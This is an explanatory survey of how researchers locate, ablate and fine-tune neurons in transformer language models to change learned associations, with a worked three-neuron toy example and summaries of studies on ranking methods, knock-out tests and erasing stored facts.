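# Neuron ablation and fine-tuning to rewrite a language model's associations on chosen topics

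## What an association in a language model is, and what ablation and fine-tuning do to it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Training adjusts its weights, millions or billions of stored numbers, until it is good at predicting the next word in a very large body of writing. The trained model holds associations, which are learned links between a subject and an answer, a property or an attitude. After "The Eiffel Tower is in", a typical model writes "Paris". After the name of a company or a public figure, it may produce praise more readily than criticism.

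People sometimes want to change a model's associations because a fact is out of date, the model attaches a stereotype to a group, or it reproduces material that its makers want to remove. Training a new model is expensive, so researchers try to alter the existing one. One approach works on neurons, the small numerical units inside the model. Researchers find the neurons tied to a topic, switch them off or damp them, and train the model towards a different answer. It is hard to tell whether the old association is then gone or only hidden, and what else in the model has changed.

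### How a transformer predicts the next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to them. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares this running total, called the residual stream, to a highway that connects all the parts of the model. Because the parts add to the stream, researchers can split a prediction into the contributions of separate parts, and work on single neurons depends heavily on this.

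Each layer has an attention block, which carries information from one position in the text to another, followed by a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary, which gives each token a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

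In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) draw on earlier work to describe roughly how a model recalls a fact. Early attention layers combine the parts of a name at its last token. Feed-forward blocks at that position then work like a database, using the name as the query and adding what the model has stored about the named subject. Later attention layers select the attribute the sentence calls for, such as a place, and carry it to the position where the model predicts the next word.

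Zucchet and colleagues also separate knowledge from memorisation, which matters for what counts as an association. A model that can complete only one particular sentence about Paris has memorised a string. To rule out memorisation, they tested their models on each person with wordings that the training texts had never used for that person.

### The feed-forward block as a key-value memory

A feed-forward block multiplies the incoming vector by one matrix, applies a simple function to the result, and multiplies again by a second matrix. The first multiplication widens the vector, typically to four times its length. A neuron is one coordinate of this wider vector, and its activation is its value for a given piece of text.

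Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed the reading of this arithmetic on which much later work rests. Write x for the incoming vector. Neuron i has a key kᵢ, taken from the first matrix, and a value vᵢ, taken from the second. Leaving out constants, the block computes

output = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

The product x · kᵢ measures how well the text so far matches the key. The function f turns this product into the activation. In their model, f is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The block then multiplies the value vᵢ by the activation and adds the result to the stream. Multiplying a value by the model's output matrix shows which words' scores the value raises and which it lowers.

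Geva and colleagues studied what the keys match in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons in each layer. They picked 160 neurons at random and, for each one, retrieved the 25 training passages that activated it most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. In the lower nine layers, most patterns were shallow, such as passages ending in "substitutes". In the higher layers, the patterns were more often topics, and one neuron in the top layer fired for passages about television shows.

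The evidence on the values is weaker. If a value stores what comes next, its top word should match the word that followed the passage that activated the neuron most. In the lower ten layers, the two almost never matched. From layer 11, the match rate rose to 3.5 per cent. Chance would give 0.0004 per cent, so the effect is real, but it appeared in only a small minority of neurons.

Neurons also act in large groups. A typical passage activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68 per cent of passages the layer's top word was not the top word of any neuron in it. These numbers fit better with an association being the sum of many neurons' contributions, some of which work against it, than with each neuron storing one fact.

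Neurons in newer models seem harder to interpret. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50 neurons from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. One author judged each neuron from the ten passages that activated it most strongly. Eight neurons responded to a concept, six to something superficial such as a particular word, and 36 showed no clear pattern. Part of the contrast with the older result probably comes from the older study's low standard, which required a pattern to appear in only three of 25 passages. *MemoryLLM* (2026) raises a further difficulty that applies to both studies. The vector that reaches a key already mixes in the surrounding context, so researchers can only infer what the key matches by searching through a lot of text.

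Many current models use a modified block, SwiGLU, in which another learned matrix supplies a multiplier for each neuron. Ye and colleagues apply the key-value reading to this design too. Activations in SwiGLU can be clearly negative, and a neuron with a negative activation pushes down the words it would push up if its activation were positive.

### Why one neuron serves several concepts

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can recur across contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. Neurons do not match concepts one to one. In the model Geva and colleagues studied, one neuron fired both for passages ending in the word "press", including instructions to press a button, and for passages about the news media. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron that responds to city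 names, date formats and pieces of code. Such neurons are usually called polysemantic.

The standard explanation is superposition. A model may have more patterns to store than it has neurons. If most patterns are rare, two of them seldom appear in the same passage, so the model can spread each pattern over many neurons and let the patterns overlap, with some interference. A feature is a direction in the model's internal state that represents one such pattern. Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses the model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. The features it finds are not always readable. In the test by Ye and colleagues, 9 of 50 autoencoder features were conceptual, compared with 8 of 50 plain neurons.

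A neuron can respond to several concepts even without superposition, because the concepts' directions may not line up with individual neurons. Suppose concept A gives two neurons the activations (1, 1) and concept B gives them (1, −1). The two directions are at right angles, so they do not interfere, but the first neuron fires for both concepts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes this point in general form and adds that polysemantic neurons also arise in models with spare capacity. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

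Spelling also accounts for some of the overlap. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) compared neurons' responses to one word with two meanings ("bank" as lender and as riverside) and to two words with one meaning. In models from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, a shared spelling consistently produced more overlap than a shared meaning. Filtering out this effect made edits to a model's knowledge more selective.

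Switching off a neuron to target one concept can disturb others. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) contrasts this with the "grandmother cell" of older neuroscience, a hypothetical neuron that fires only at the thought of one's grandmother. If each concept had its own cell like this, one could be removed without disturbing the rest. Because concepts are instead patterns spread over shared neurons, damage at one point affects how the whole network interacts, and its effects become hard to attribute.

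### The interventions

Before changing a model, researchers have to find the parts tied to an association, a search called localisation. A concept neuron is one that a scoring method ranks as strongly tied to the chosen concept. A high rank does not prove that the neuron affects the model's output, because a later layer may cancel a strong activation, as Zhang and colleagues note.

Ablation removes a neuron's signal. Zero ablation sets the neuron's activation or weights to zero. If the activation stays near 3 on almost all text, later layers have adapted to that value, so changing it to zero disrupts them. Mean ablation instead sets the activation to its average, which removes only the part of the signal specific to the current text.

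Gating is milder than ablation. Researchers multiply the neuron's activation by a number between 0 and 1 to partly reduce its contribution. (This differs from the multiplier in a SwiGLU block, which is part of the model and changes with every input.) Freezing leaves a neuron active but prevents training from changing its weights, which protects what the neuron already does.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a small, chosen set of texts. For each text, the training program computes a loss, usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the desired next word. It then adjusts every trainable weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. When fine-tuning is used to remove an association, the forget set contains the texts whose influence should be removed, and the retain set contains the texts on which the model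 should still perform well. A removed association can return when the model is trained further. This is called relearning, and it has happened with concepts removed by pruning.

### A toy model with three neurons

The following invented example is far smaller than any real model, with three neurons and only two possible answers, Paris and Rome. Neuron 1 can stand for Parisian sights, neuron 2 for French culture, and neuron 3 for famous monuments in general.

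The prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" gives the neurons activations of (2, 1, 1). The neurons' weights on the score "Paris minus Rome" are (2, 0.5, −0.5), so the score is 2 × 2 + 1 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 4. With only two possible answers, softmax reduces to P(Paris) = 1 / (1 + e^−score), which gives 0.98.

Setting the activation of neuron 1 to zero leaves contributions that cancel, so the score is 0 and P(Paris) is 0.5. This removes the old answer without supplying a new one. A real model has a large vocabulary, so the outcome would more likely be whichever other word had the next-highest score.

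When the ablated model is then fine-tuned with cross-entropy loss and a learning rate of 1, one gradient step changes each weight by (target − P(Paris)) × activation, where the target is 1 for Paris and 0 for Rome. A step towards Rome lowers the last two weights by 0.5 each, to (0, −1), so the score becomes −1 and P(Rome) becomes 0.73. A step towards Paris from the same ablated model raises them by 0.5 each, to (1, 0), and P(Paris) becomes 0.73. The training data alone therefore determine which answer the model learns.

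The prompt "The Louvre is in", which gives activations of (1, 2, 0), shows the side effect on an answer that was not meant to change. For comparison, the table also includes one fine-tuning step towards Rome without ablation.

| State of the toy model | Weights of neurons 1, 2, 3 | Eiffel Tower: P(Paris) | Louvre: P(Paris) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 0.5, −0.5 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Neuron 1 ablated | off, 0.5, −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
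| Ablated, then one step towards Rome | off, 0, −1 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Ablated, then one step towards Paris | off, 1, 0 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| No ablation, one step towards Rome | 0.04, −0.48, −1.48 | 0.13 | 0.28 |

Ablation alone takes the Louvre from 0.95 to 0.73, because the Louvre also used neuron 1. The fine-tuning step towards Rome then takes it down to 0.5, because with neuron 1 off, the Louvre's score came only from neuron 2, and the training cut that neuron's weight to 0. In the last row, fine-tuning alone moved the Eiffel Tower further towards Rome than ablation followed by fine-tuning did, because the model's confident error produced a larger step. An experiment that combines the two therefore needs a fine-tuning-only control to show how much the ablation contributed.

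Freezing neuron 2 during the step towards Rome would have kept the Louvre at 0.73. But the edit would have been weaker because only neuron 3 could change, and P(Rome) for the Eiffel Tower would have reached 0.62 instead of 0.73.

The toy model also shows how ablation can hide an association. While neuron 1 is off, its activation is zero, so the training step leaves its weight at 2. If the neuron is switched back on after the step towards Rome, the score for the Eiffel Tower is 4 + 0 − 1 = 3, and P(Paris) returns to 0.95. Deleting the weight instead of silencing the activation prevents this, but the neuron still fires, so training can rebuild the weight. A single step towards Paris would raise P(Paris) from 0.5 to 0.95.

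In real networks, training takes many small steps and usually changes the keys as well as the values. Thousands of neurons in later layers can also amplify or offset what happens in one block. Barez and colleagues caution that even a causally confirmed mechanism does not guarantee reliable control of the behaviour it produces.

### Efficacy, generalisation and locality

Researchers judge a rewritten association by three measures. Efficacy is how often the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. Generalisation is how often it gives the new answer to paraphrases of that prompt. Locality is how well it keeps its original answers to unrelated prompts.

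In the toy model, the step towards Rome after ablation succeeds on efficacy because Rome is now the more likely answer to the edited prompt. Generalisation depends on which neurons a paraphrase activates. If "Visitors will find the Eiffel Tower in" gave activations of (2, 1, 0), the edited model would return a score of 0, and the new answer would not carry over to that paraphrase. The drop from 0.95 to 0.5 for the Louvre is a failure of locality.

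A high score for leaving other attributes unchanged means little if the intervention also fails to change the intended one. Ye and colleagues used RAVEL, a test that tries to change one attribute of an entity, such as Japan's capital, and checks others, such as its continent. Its isolation score is the probability that all the other attributes stay unchanged, and its causality score is the probability that the intended one changes. For neurons in the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, isolation was 0.95 and causality was 0.01, so the interventions left nearly everything unchanged, including the attribute they were meant to alter.

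Fine-tuning can fail in the opposite way, by damaging associations it was not meant to change. Zucchet and colleagues trained a small transformer on invented biographies, each with a birthplace, an employer and four other attributes, and then fine-tuned it on biographies of new people. The new biographies never contradicted an old fact, but within a few hundred steps the model's performance on the original people collapsed, while it had learned very little about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the new training set reduced the final damage but did not prevent the initial drop. Zucchet and colleagues trace the loss mainly to the feed-forward associations, because the attention patterns stayed stable throughout and a network with one hidden layer and no attention reproduced the main effects.

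## Ranking studies: finding the neurons that respond to a concept

To change an association through its neurons, researchers first have to choose which neurons to change. Ye and colleagues read 50 neurons by hand in Gemma-2-2B, a small model, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) counts 239,616 feed-forward neurons in that model, so reading them all is impractical. Researchers instead score every neuron and rank the neurons by score. Some scores measure how differently a neuron behaves on text about the concept, and others measure how much the neuron changes the model's answer. A neuron can rank high on one kind of score and low on the other.

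### Differences in average activation

The simplest score needs nothing but labelled words. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, average the activations of all words that carry the same label and then compare the averages. If q(z) is the average vector for label z, the scores are

r = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|

where the sum runs over all pairs of labels and the subtraction is done coordinate by coordinate. With only two labels, such as past and present tense, a coordinate's score is simply the gap between its two averages. These coordinates are not feed-forward neurons. They are the 768 numbers that represent a word after a given layer, and Antverg and Belinkov took them from layers 2, 7 and 12 of two multilingual models, M-BERT and XLM-R.

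Here is an invented case with four words and three coordinates.

| Coordinate | walked | slept | walks | sleeps | Past average | Present average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| B | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| C | 8.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 1.1 |

Coordinate C ranks first, although its value is high for "walked" and nearly as high for "sleeps". Coordinate A ranks second, although it separates the tenses perfectly. The score doesn't account for how much the values vary around their average. With thousands of words, a chance gap like C's would shrink, but coordinates with generally large values would still have an advantage.

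*Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) uses the same method to compare one concept with all others, ranking neurons by the absolute difference between their average activation on the concept's words and on all other words. The stated reasons are that the method is fast, since it only averages and sorts, and that it doesn't depend on a trained classifier, whose flaws could distort the ranking. Experiments on unlearning use a related score based on variance, and experiments on political stance use one based on the contrast between left-wing and right-wing text.

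An average can also hide several concepts in one neuron. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) describes neurons whose activations form a bell-shaped distribution for each concept, centred on a different value. Such a neuron may rank high for one concept and still encode others at different activation levels.

### Information that is present and information that the model uses

Many earlier rankings relied on a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a label from a model's activations. Antverg and Belinkov compared their score with two such rankings. The linear ranking sorts coordinates by the size of their weights in the probe. The Gaussian ranking assumes that activations follow bell curves and adds one coordinate at a time, always the one that most improves the probe.

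Researchers usually check such a ranking by training a probe on only the top coordinates and measuring its accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov ran this check on 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer. In some, the Gaussian probe using random or even the lowest-ranked coordinates beat the linear probe using its own top coordinates, so accuracy depends on the classifier as well as the ranking. The check is also weak because random coordinates can score nearly as well as top-ranked ones. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) found that a classifier for parts of speech in BERT, an older 12-layer model, reached 92 per cent accuracy with 100 random coordinates and 96 per cent with the top 100 by mean difference.

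A probe also cannot show whether the model uses the information the probe reads. To test this, Antverg and Belinkov shifted the top-ranked coordinates away from one label's average and towards another's, then checked which word the model predicted. They counted a success when only the word's attribute changed, as from "makes" to "made". For Spanish gender at layer 2, shifting the top 50 coordinates ranked by mean difference succeeded for 37 per cent of predictions, compared with 29 per cent for the top 50 in the linear ranking and 25 per cent for the top 80 in the Gaussian ranking.

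Mean difference usually did best on this test in M-BERT, although it usually did worse than the other two methods with probes. But it was not very selective. In the Spanish example, the model got 49 per cent of words wrong after the shift, so about a quarter of the errors involved more than a change of gender. The high-ranking coordinates evidently served other purposes too.

### Integrated gradients and the influence on one answer

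In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) score neurons by their effect on a particular answer. They use BERT, which has 3,072 feed-forward neurons in each of its 12 layers, and prompts that leave out the answer, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___".

The gradient, the rate at which the answer's probability changes when a neuron's activation changes slightly, can badly understate the neuron's influence when the model is confident. In the three-neuron toy model of the previous section, the probability of Paris is 0.98, and a small change to neuron 1 hardly moves it. Multiplying the gradient by the activation gives an estimate of 0.07 for how much the probability would fall if the activation were set to zero, but the actual fall is 0.48.

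Dai and colleagues avoid this by scaling the activation up from zero and adding up the gradients along the way, a technique called integrated gradients. If a is the neuron's actual activation and P(αa) is the probability of the correct answer when the activation is a fraction α of that value, then

score = a × ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα

where P′ is the slope of P. Computers approximate the integral with a sum, and Dai and colleagues used 20 steps. For neuron 1 of the toy model, 20 steps give 0.46 and the exact integral gives 0.48. The exact value matches the effect of switching the neuron off, and this holds whenever the formula scales one neuron and leaves the others as they are. So the score estimates how much the neuron matters to this answer, for this prompt, with the rest of the network in its present state.

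Testing a single prompt would also pick up neurons that respond to its grammar or to particular words. Dai and colleagues therefore used several wordings for each fact, with a total of 253,448 prompts for 27,738 facts. For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored above a fifth of the highest score. They then kept only the neurons shared by enough of the fact's prompts, starting with a cut-off of 70 per cent.

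This left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact. That number is partly a product of the procedure, which adjusted the cut-off for each relation, such as "capital of", until the average was between two and five. It is therefore not good evidence that BERT stores a fact in about four neurons.

Dai and colleagues compared neurons ranked by integrated gradients with those from a cruder ranking by plain activation, filtered in the same way. With integrated gradients, two facts about the same relation shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, and two facts about different relations shared 0.09. With plain activation, the figures were 2.85 and 1.92, which means that many of the selected neurons were active whatever the fact. The neurons chosen by integrated gradients also responded to new text from the web. Their average activation was 0.485 on prompts made from passages that named both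 the subject and the answer, and 0.019 on prompts from passages collected for the subject alone. Dai and colleagues then suppressed and amplified the neurons, which is a knock-out test and a stronger check than the ranking.

Even an accurate measure of influence does not show where the model stores an association. In the toy model, neuron 2 scores only 0.01 for the Eiffel Tower prompt, so a cut-off at a fifth of the top score would discard it. With neuron 1 off, the same calculation gives neuron 2 a score of 0.12. Neuron 2 already held part of the link to Paris, but it made almost no difference while neuron 1 was on. An experimenter who removed only the top-ranked neuron would leave that part of the link in place.

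The opposite mistake is also possible. A neuron in a late layer may score high because it passes on an answer that earlier layers have already retrieved. Dai and colleagues found most of their knowledge neurons in the topmost layers, which is consistent with those layers either storing facts or turning retrieved facts into words. A high-scoring neuron may also contribute to more than one association. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) summarises tests by Chang and colleagues in which localisation found neurons that contributed to a memorised passage, but removing them often also affected other memorised passages.

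### NEAT and the single concept vector

Integrated gradients suit facts with one right answer, but a broad concept such as hate speech has no such answer, and scoring every neuron on thousands of examples takes a lot of compute. *NEAT* (Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra, 2025) reduces the examples to one vector before scoring any neurons.

They ran 2,000 hateful Wikipedia comments through GPT-2 large, an older model with 36 layers and 774 million parameters. For each comment, they averaged the last layer's vectors over all tokens, and then they averaged the results over all comments. The outcome is a concept vector with 1,280 numbers, the width of the model's residual stream. They fed this vector into the model in place of a word and switched off one feed-forward neuron at a time, by setting its column in the block's second matrix to zero. The score is

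E = Σ |log p(t) without the neuron − log p(t) with the neuron|

where the sum runs over a list of words t chosen to represent the concept.

Testing each of n neurons on each of m examples takes about n × m forward passes, while NEAT needs about n. If each feed-forward block in GPT-2 large is four times as wide as the residual stream, the model has 184,320 feed-forward neurons. Testing them all on 2,000 examples would take about 369 million passes. Using the concept vector takes 184,320, plus 2,000 to build the vector.

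The saving depends on strong assumptions, including that an average of last-layer vectors is a meaningful input to the first layer and that later layers do not matter much. The calculation sends the altered block's output straight to the model's final word scores, so it leaves out any later layer that would cancel or amplify the change.

Because the formula uses absolute values, it also treats opposite effects alike. A neuron whose removal halves the probability of an insult gets the same score as one whose removal doubles it, even though switching off the second would work against someone trying to suppress hate speech. A neuron that affects nearly all words can also rank high for hate without being specific to it.

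For gender stereotypes, Kavuri and colleagues deal with this last problem by subtracting a neuron's total effect on words such as "she" and "mother" from its total effect on words such as "he" and "father", so a neuron that affects both groups equally scores zero. The hate ranking has no comparable control. They checked it by switching off the top ten neurons on only ten sentences, all from the 2,000 comments used to build the vector, so the test doesn't show how well the ranking carries over to other hateful text.

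### How far different scores agree

Fan and colleagues measured how much six ranking methods agree on which neurons to select in BERT and two related models. The choice of method would matter less if they selected the same ones. Like Antverg and Belinkov, Fan and colleagues used the 768 coordinates of a word's representation. They compared each method's top 10 to 50 coordinates for parts of speech and other linguistic categories.

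The six methods included mean difference, the Gaussian ranking, and three linear probes that differ in how training penalises large weights. Lasso pushes most weights to zero, leaving a few coordinates, ridge spreads weight over groups of similar coordinates, and ElasticNet combines the two penalties. The sixth method, intersection over union (IoU), measures the overlap between the words on which a coordinate exceeds a threshold and the concept's words.

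| Pair of methods | Overlap of top coordinates in BERT |
|---|---|
| Mean difference and ElasticNet | up to 66% |
| ElasticNet and lasso | up to 64% |
| Mean difference and lasso | 55% |
| Mean difference and IoU | at most 30% |
| Ridge and any other method | at most 29% |
| Random choice and any method | under 3% |

All the methods agree more than they would by chance, though Fan and colleagues' figure of over 60 per cent applies only to the best pairs. They also calculated each method's average overlap with the others on a stricter measure, which divides the number of coordinates two methods share by the number that either one selects. Mean difference had the highest average, 0.27, and the Gaussian ranking the lowest, 0.09. Mean difference and IoU mostly chose different coordinates even though both work directly from activations, so scores based on similar reasoning don't necessarily give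 similar results.

Antverg and Belinkov also found that their rankings only partly agreed. In every combination they tried, all three rankings shared more of their top 100 coordinates than the 1.7 expected by chance. The mean-difference ranking was also fairly stable across languages. For grammatical number, Spanish and French shared 70 of their top 100 coordinates at layer 7 of M-BERT, compared with 13 expected by chance.

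Fan and colleagues suggest that neurons chosen by several methods are more likely to be informative. This is a reasonable first filter, but they acknowledge that a group of similar methods could outvote a better one that finds different neurons. Methods that all measure correlation can also select the same neurons even if the model does not use them. The comparison leaves out methods that start from a predicted answer, such as integrated gradients, so it does not show whether a concept's mean-difference neurons are also the ones that influence the model's answers about it.

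### Features in place of neurons

Because one neuron often responds to several concepts, a better way of scoring neurons may not help much, so some researchers rank the features of a sparse autoencoder instead. The autoencoder multiplies a vector h from inside the model by a learned matrix and applies a simple function to get the feature activations. It then multiplies these activations by a second matrix to reconstruct h approximately. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many features at once.

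In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared features with neurons as carriers of facts in two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Because a feature is not a physical part of the model, they removed features by computing the features of a vector, setting the chosen ones to zero, rebuilding the vector and putting it back into the model. For neurons, they only had to set the activations to zero. They measured the drop in the correct answer's probability as a fraction of its original value.

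The best features came from the residual stream just after the feed-forward block. Removing the selected features cut the probability by about 85 per cent, 1.9 times the effect of removing the selected neurons. Features are also easier to describe. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to predict when each unit would be active, then correlated its predictions with the real activations. The correlation was about 0.6 for these features, roughly four times the figure for neurons.

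The method could explain part of the gap in influence. These features come from a different place in the model than the neurons, although features taken from the feed-forward activations did almost as well. A rebuilt vector also contains the autoencoder's error, which can lower the answer's probability no matter which features the experimenter removes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* computes this error on the original input and adds it back, so inserting the autoencoder does not change the model's output.

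Chen and colleagues tested more directly whether a unit serves one purpose. They selected the features and neurons tied to facts about five relations, then gave the model sets of 2,591 facts in which the share about those relations rose from 0 to 100 per cent. The features' average activation rose steadily with that share. The neurons were clearly active even at 0 per cent, and their activation changed little as the share rose, so they were also responding to unrelated facts.

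Chen and colleagues then tried to erase private information. They invented 1,500 facts, such as a named person's social security number, and wrote six versions of a question about each. They then fine-tuned the models until the models learned the answers. To erase a fact through neurons, they set each chosen neuron's whole column in the second feed-forward matrix to zero. To erase it through features, they used the autoencoder to trace each feature back to the weights it affects most, and set only those weights to zero.

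Their generalisation score is the probability that the model fails to answer a private question when the question is worded differently than it was during erasure. A high score is good, because a model that still outputs a private number when the question is reworded has not lost that number.

| Measure | Features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability: failure on the original private questions | about 0.8 | about 0.65 |
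| Generalisation: failure on reworded private questions | about 0.7 | about 0.25 |
| Locality: correct answers to unrelated questions | about 0.7 | about 0.2 |
| Relative change in perplexity, a measure of error on ordinary text | about 0.1 | about 0.3 |

A generalisation score of 0.25 means that, after the neuron edit, the model still answered about three quarters of the reworded questions. The feature edit did much better and caused less damage elsewhere, but some of its advantage may come from removing individual weights, where the neuron edit removed whole columns. The model had also learned the facts only in a short round of fine-tuning, and facts from its original training may be harder to separate from everything else. Even when a model fails to answer, the information may still be in its weights.

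More recent work makes the case against neurons look weaker. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of units that makes Meta's Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". They fixed every other unit at its average activation and measured how much of the model's preference for "have" over "has" remained.

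Earlier studies compared features with the outputs of the feed-forward block. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside the block, which are neurons in the usual sense, and needed about 100 times fewer units. They also replaced integrated gradients, which can be noisy in deep models, with a score called RelP. RelP treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed for the current input and needs one backward pass instead of ten. With both changes, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, and the set of features needed was no longer smaller.

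This conflicts with Chen and colleagues less directly than it may seem. Arora and colleagues asked how few units can carry a behaviour, mainly with grammar, and a small set of neurons can do that even if each neuron also serves other concepts. Those other uses still matter to someone who wants to change one association and leave the rest alone. Features, however, require an additional trained network and reproduce the model imperfectly, and Chen and colleagues describe their way of translating features back into weights as suboptimal.

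Neurons avoid the translation problem, but there can be many to interpret. When Arora and colleagues traced how the chat version of the same model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, their method returned 257 neurons. They hand-picked 23 with meaningful descriptions.

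## Knock-out experiments: switching neurons off without retraining

A knock-out experiment tests whether the neurons ranked as important affect the model's answers. The experimenter runs a prompt, silences the chosen neurons, runs the prompt again and compares the answers. No weights change, so any difference comes from the missing signal and from how the rest of the network responds to its absence. Depending on the model, the layer and the method, silencing highly ranked neurons has lowered the probability of the right answer, raised it or left it unchanged.

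### Suppressing and doubling knowledge neurons

In 2021, Dai and colleagues ran a knock-out experiment on BERT that many later studies respond to. They used integrated gradients to select about four knowledge neurons per fact, then set those neurons' activations to zero. The probability of the correct answer fell by an average of 29 per cent in relative terms, so a probability of 0.60 would drop to about 0.43. Doubling the activations instead raised the probability by 31 per cent.

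For comparison, they zeroed and doubled a similar number of neurons chosen by activation alone. Zeroing those lowered the probability of the correct answer by only 1.5 per cent, and doubling them lowered it by 1.3 per cent, so the effect depended on which neurons they chose. With the knowledge neurons zeroed, the correct answer still kept about 70 per cent of its probability on average, so those neurons carried only part of the association. Dai and colleagues call the test a proof of concept and note that a relation spread over more neurons would need a larger intervention.

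Their test measured only the correct answer, so it didn't show whether other answers also became less likely. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) checks this for grammar. In GPT-2, suppressing the neurons tied to singular subjects made singular verbs much less likely but had essentially no effect on plural verbs. The same kind of intervention had a weaker effect in LLaMA-2, a larger model. The paper's explanation is that each neuron matters less when there are more of them.

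### When removing the top neurons helps the answer

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) repeated the test on GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model with 124 million parameters, and got the opposite result. For each of 20 factual prompts, he used integrated gradients to score the 3,072 neurons in the last feed-forward block, then zeroed the top 20. The probability of the right answer rose by 8.0 percentage points on average. It rose for 17 prompts, barely changed for two and fell for one.

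Eight neurons also each appeared in the top 20 for 16 to 19 of the 20 prompts, although the answers ranged from Paris to Jupiter. A neuron that stored one fact should not rank near the top for nearly all the prompts. Balogh had already identified these eight among 27 neurons that, in his account, adjust predictions in general ways, such as pushing them towards common words like "the" and "in". If so, removing them would let a factual answer already present in the residual stream reach the output.

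He concludes that integrated gradients finds neurons that influence an answer, which aren't necessarily the ones that store the fact. He compares them to highway signs, since changing a sign sends traffic elsewhere but the destination isn't stored in the sign. Two further tests fit this view. He added up the contributions of the other 3,040 or so neurons in the block for 160 factual prompts, and the right answer reached the top ten for only 18 prompts. He also copied the activations of the top 20 neurons from a prompt about one country's capital into a prompt about another's, which never transferred the fact in five attempts.

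The knock-out is good evidence that these neurons, as a group, were not the source of the answers. Balogh credits the attention blocks instead, but the evidence for this is weaker, since ablating attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, lowered the right answer's probability by only 1.4 points.

The size of the rise also needs an explanation. An exact integrated-gradients score for a single neuron equals the fall in the answer's probability when only that neuron is switched off, so removing a neuron with a high positive score should make the answer less likely. A rise suggests that the top 20 included neurons with large negative scores, that removing neurons together has a different effect from removing them one at a time, or that the scoring scaled many neurons at once, in which case the equality does not hold for each neuron.

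The result does not directly overturn the earlier one. Balogh tested one layer of one small model, and he leaves open whether the BERT neurons store facts. In BERT, facts about different relations shared almost no knowledge neurons, whereas in GPT-2 Small the same few neurons recurred. He also took 20 neurons from the final layer, while Dai and colleagues kept about four from across all 12 layers and required them to recur across several wordings of a fact. Earlier layers may work differently. Balogh cites research in which middle feed-forward blocks promoted correct attributes, and he found no comparable group of general-purpose neurons before the last layer.

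His measurements on ordinary text show that a small average effect can hide effects in opposite directions. Silencing five of the 27 neurons raised perplexity by 0.2 per cent overall, but raised it by 2.4 per cent where the text was least predictable and lowered it by 0.4 per cent where the text was most predictable.

### Zeroing values and shifting them

In most of their tests on M-BERT, Antverg and Belinkov could set about 400 of a word's 768 coordinates to zero in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without increasing the model's errors. When errors did appear, they rarely involved the grammatical attribute under study. The model tended to produce common words such as "and", and after 600 to 700 coordinates were zeroed, it mostly produced stray punctuation. In some tests, zeroing the lowest-ranked coordinates first worked better than zeroing the highest-ranked ones first.

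Shifting the same coordinates had a much larger effect than zeroing them. In the Spanish gender test described in the previous section, shifting the top 50 coordinates made the model get 49 per cent of words wrong, while zeroing them caused errors in 1 per cent and never changed only the gender.

Part of the gap comes from the size of the push. The shift for a coordinate is

new value = old value + α × (average for the target label − average for the present label)

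where α falls from 8 for the highest-ranked coordinate to 0 for the lowest. Take coordinate A from the invented example in the section on rankings, which averages 0.9 for past-tense verbs and 0.1 for present-tense ones. For the present-tense word "walks", its value is 0.1. Zeroing changes it by 0.1, while shifting it towards the past with α = 8 adds 6.4. The result, 6.5, is far above the value for any real word in the example.

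The formula also favours the mean-difference ranking, which selects the coordinates with the widest gaps between averages. The formula multiplies those gaps, so these coordinates receive the largest shifts. Some of the ranking's advantage over the others in this test therefore comes from the formula.

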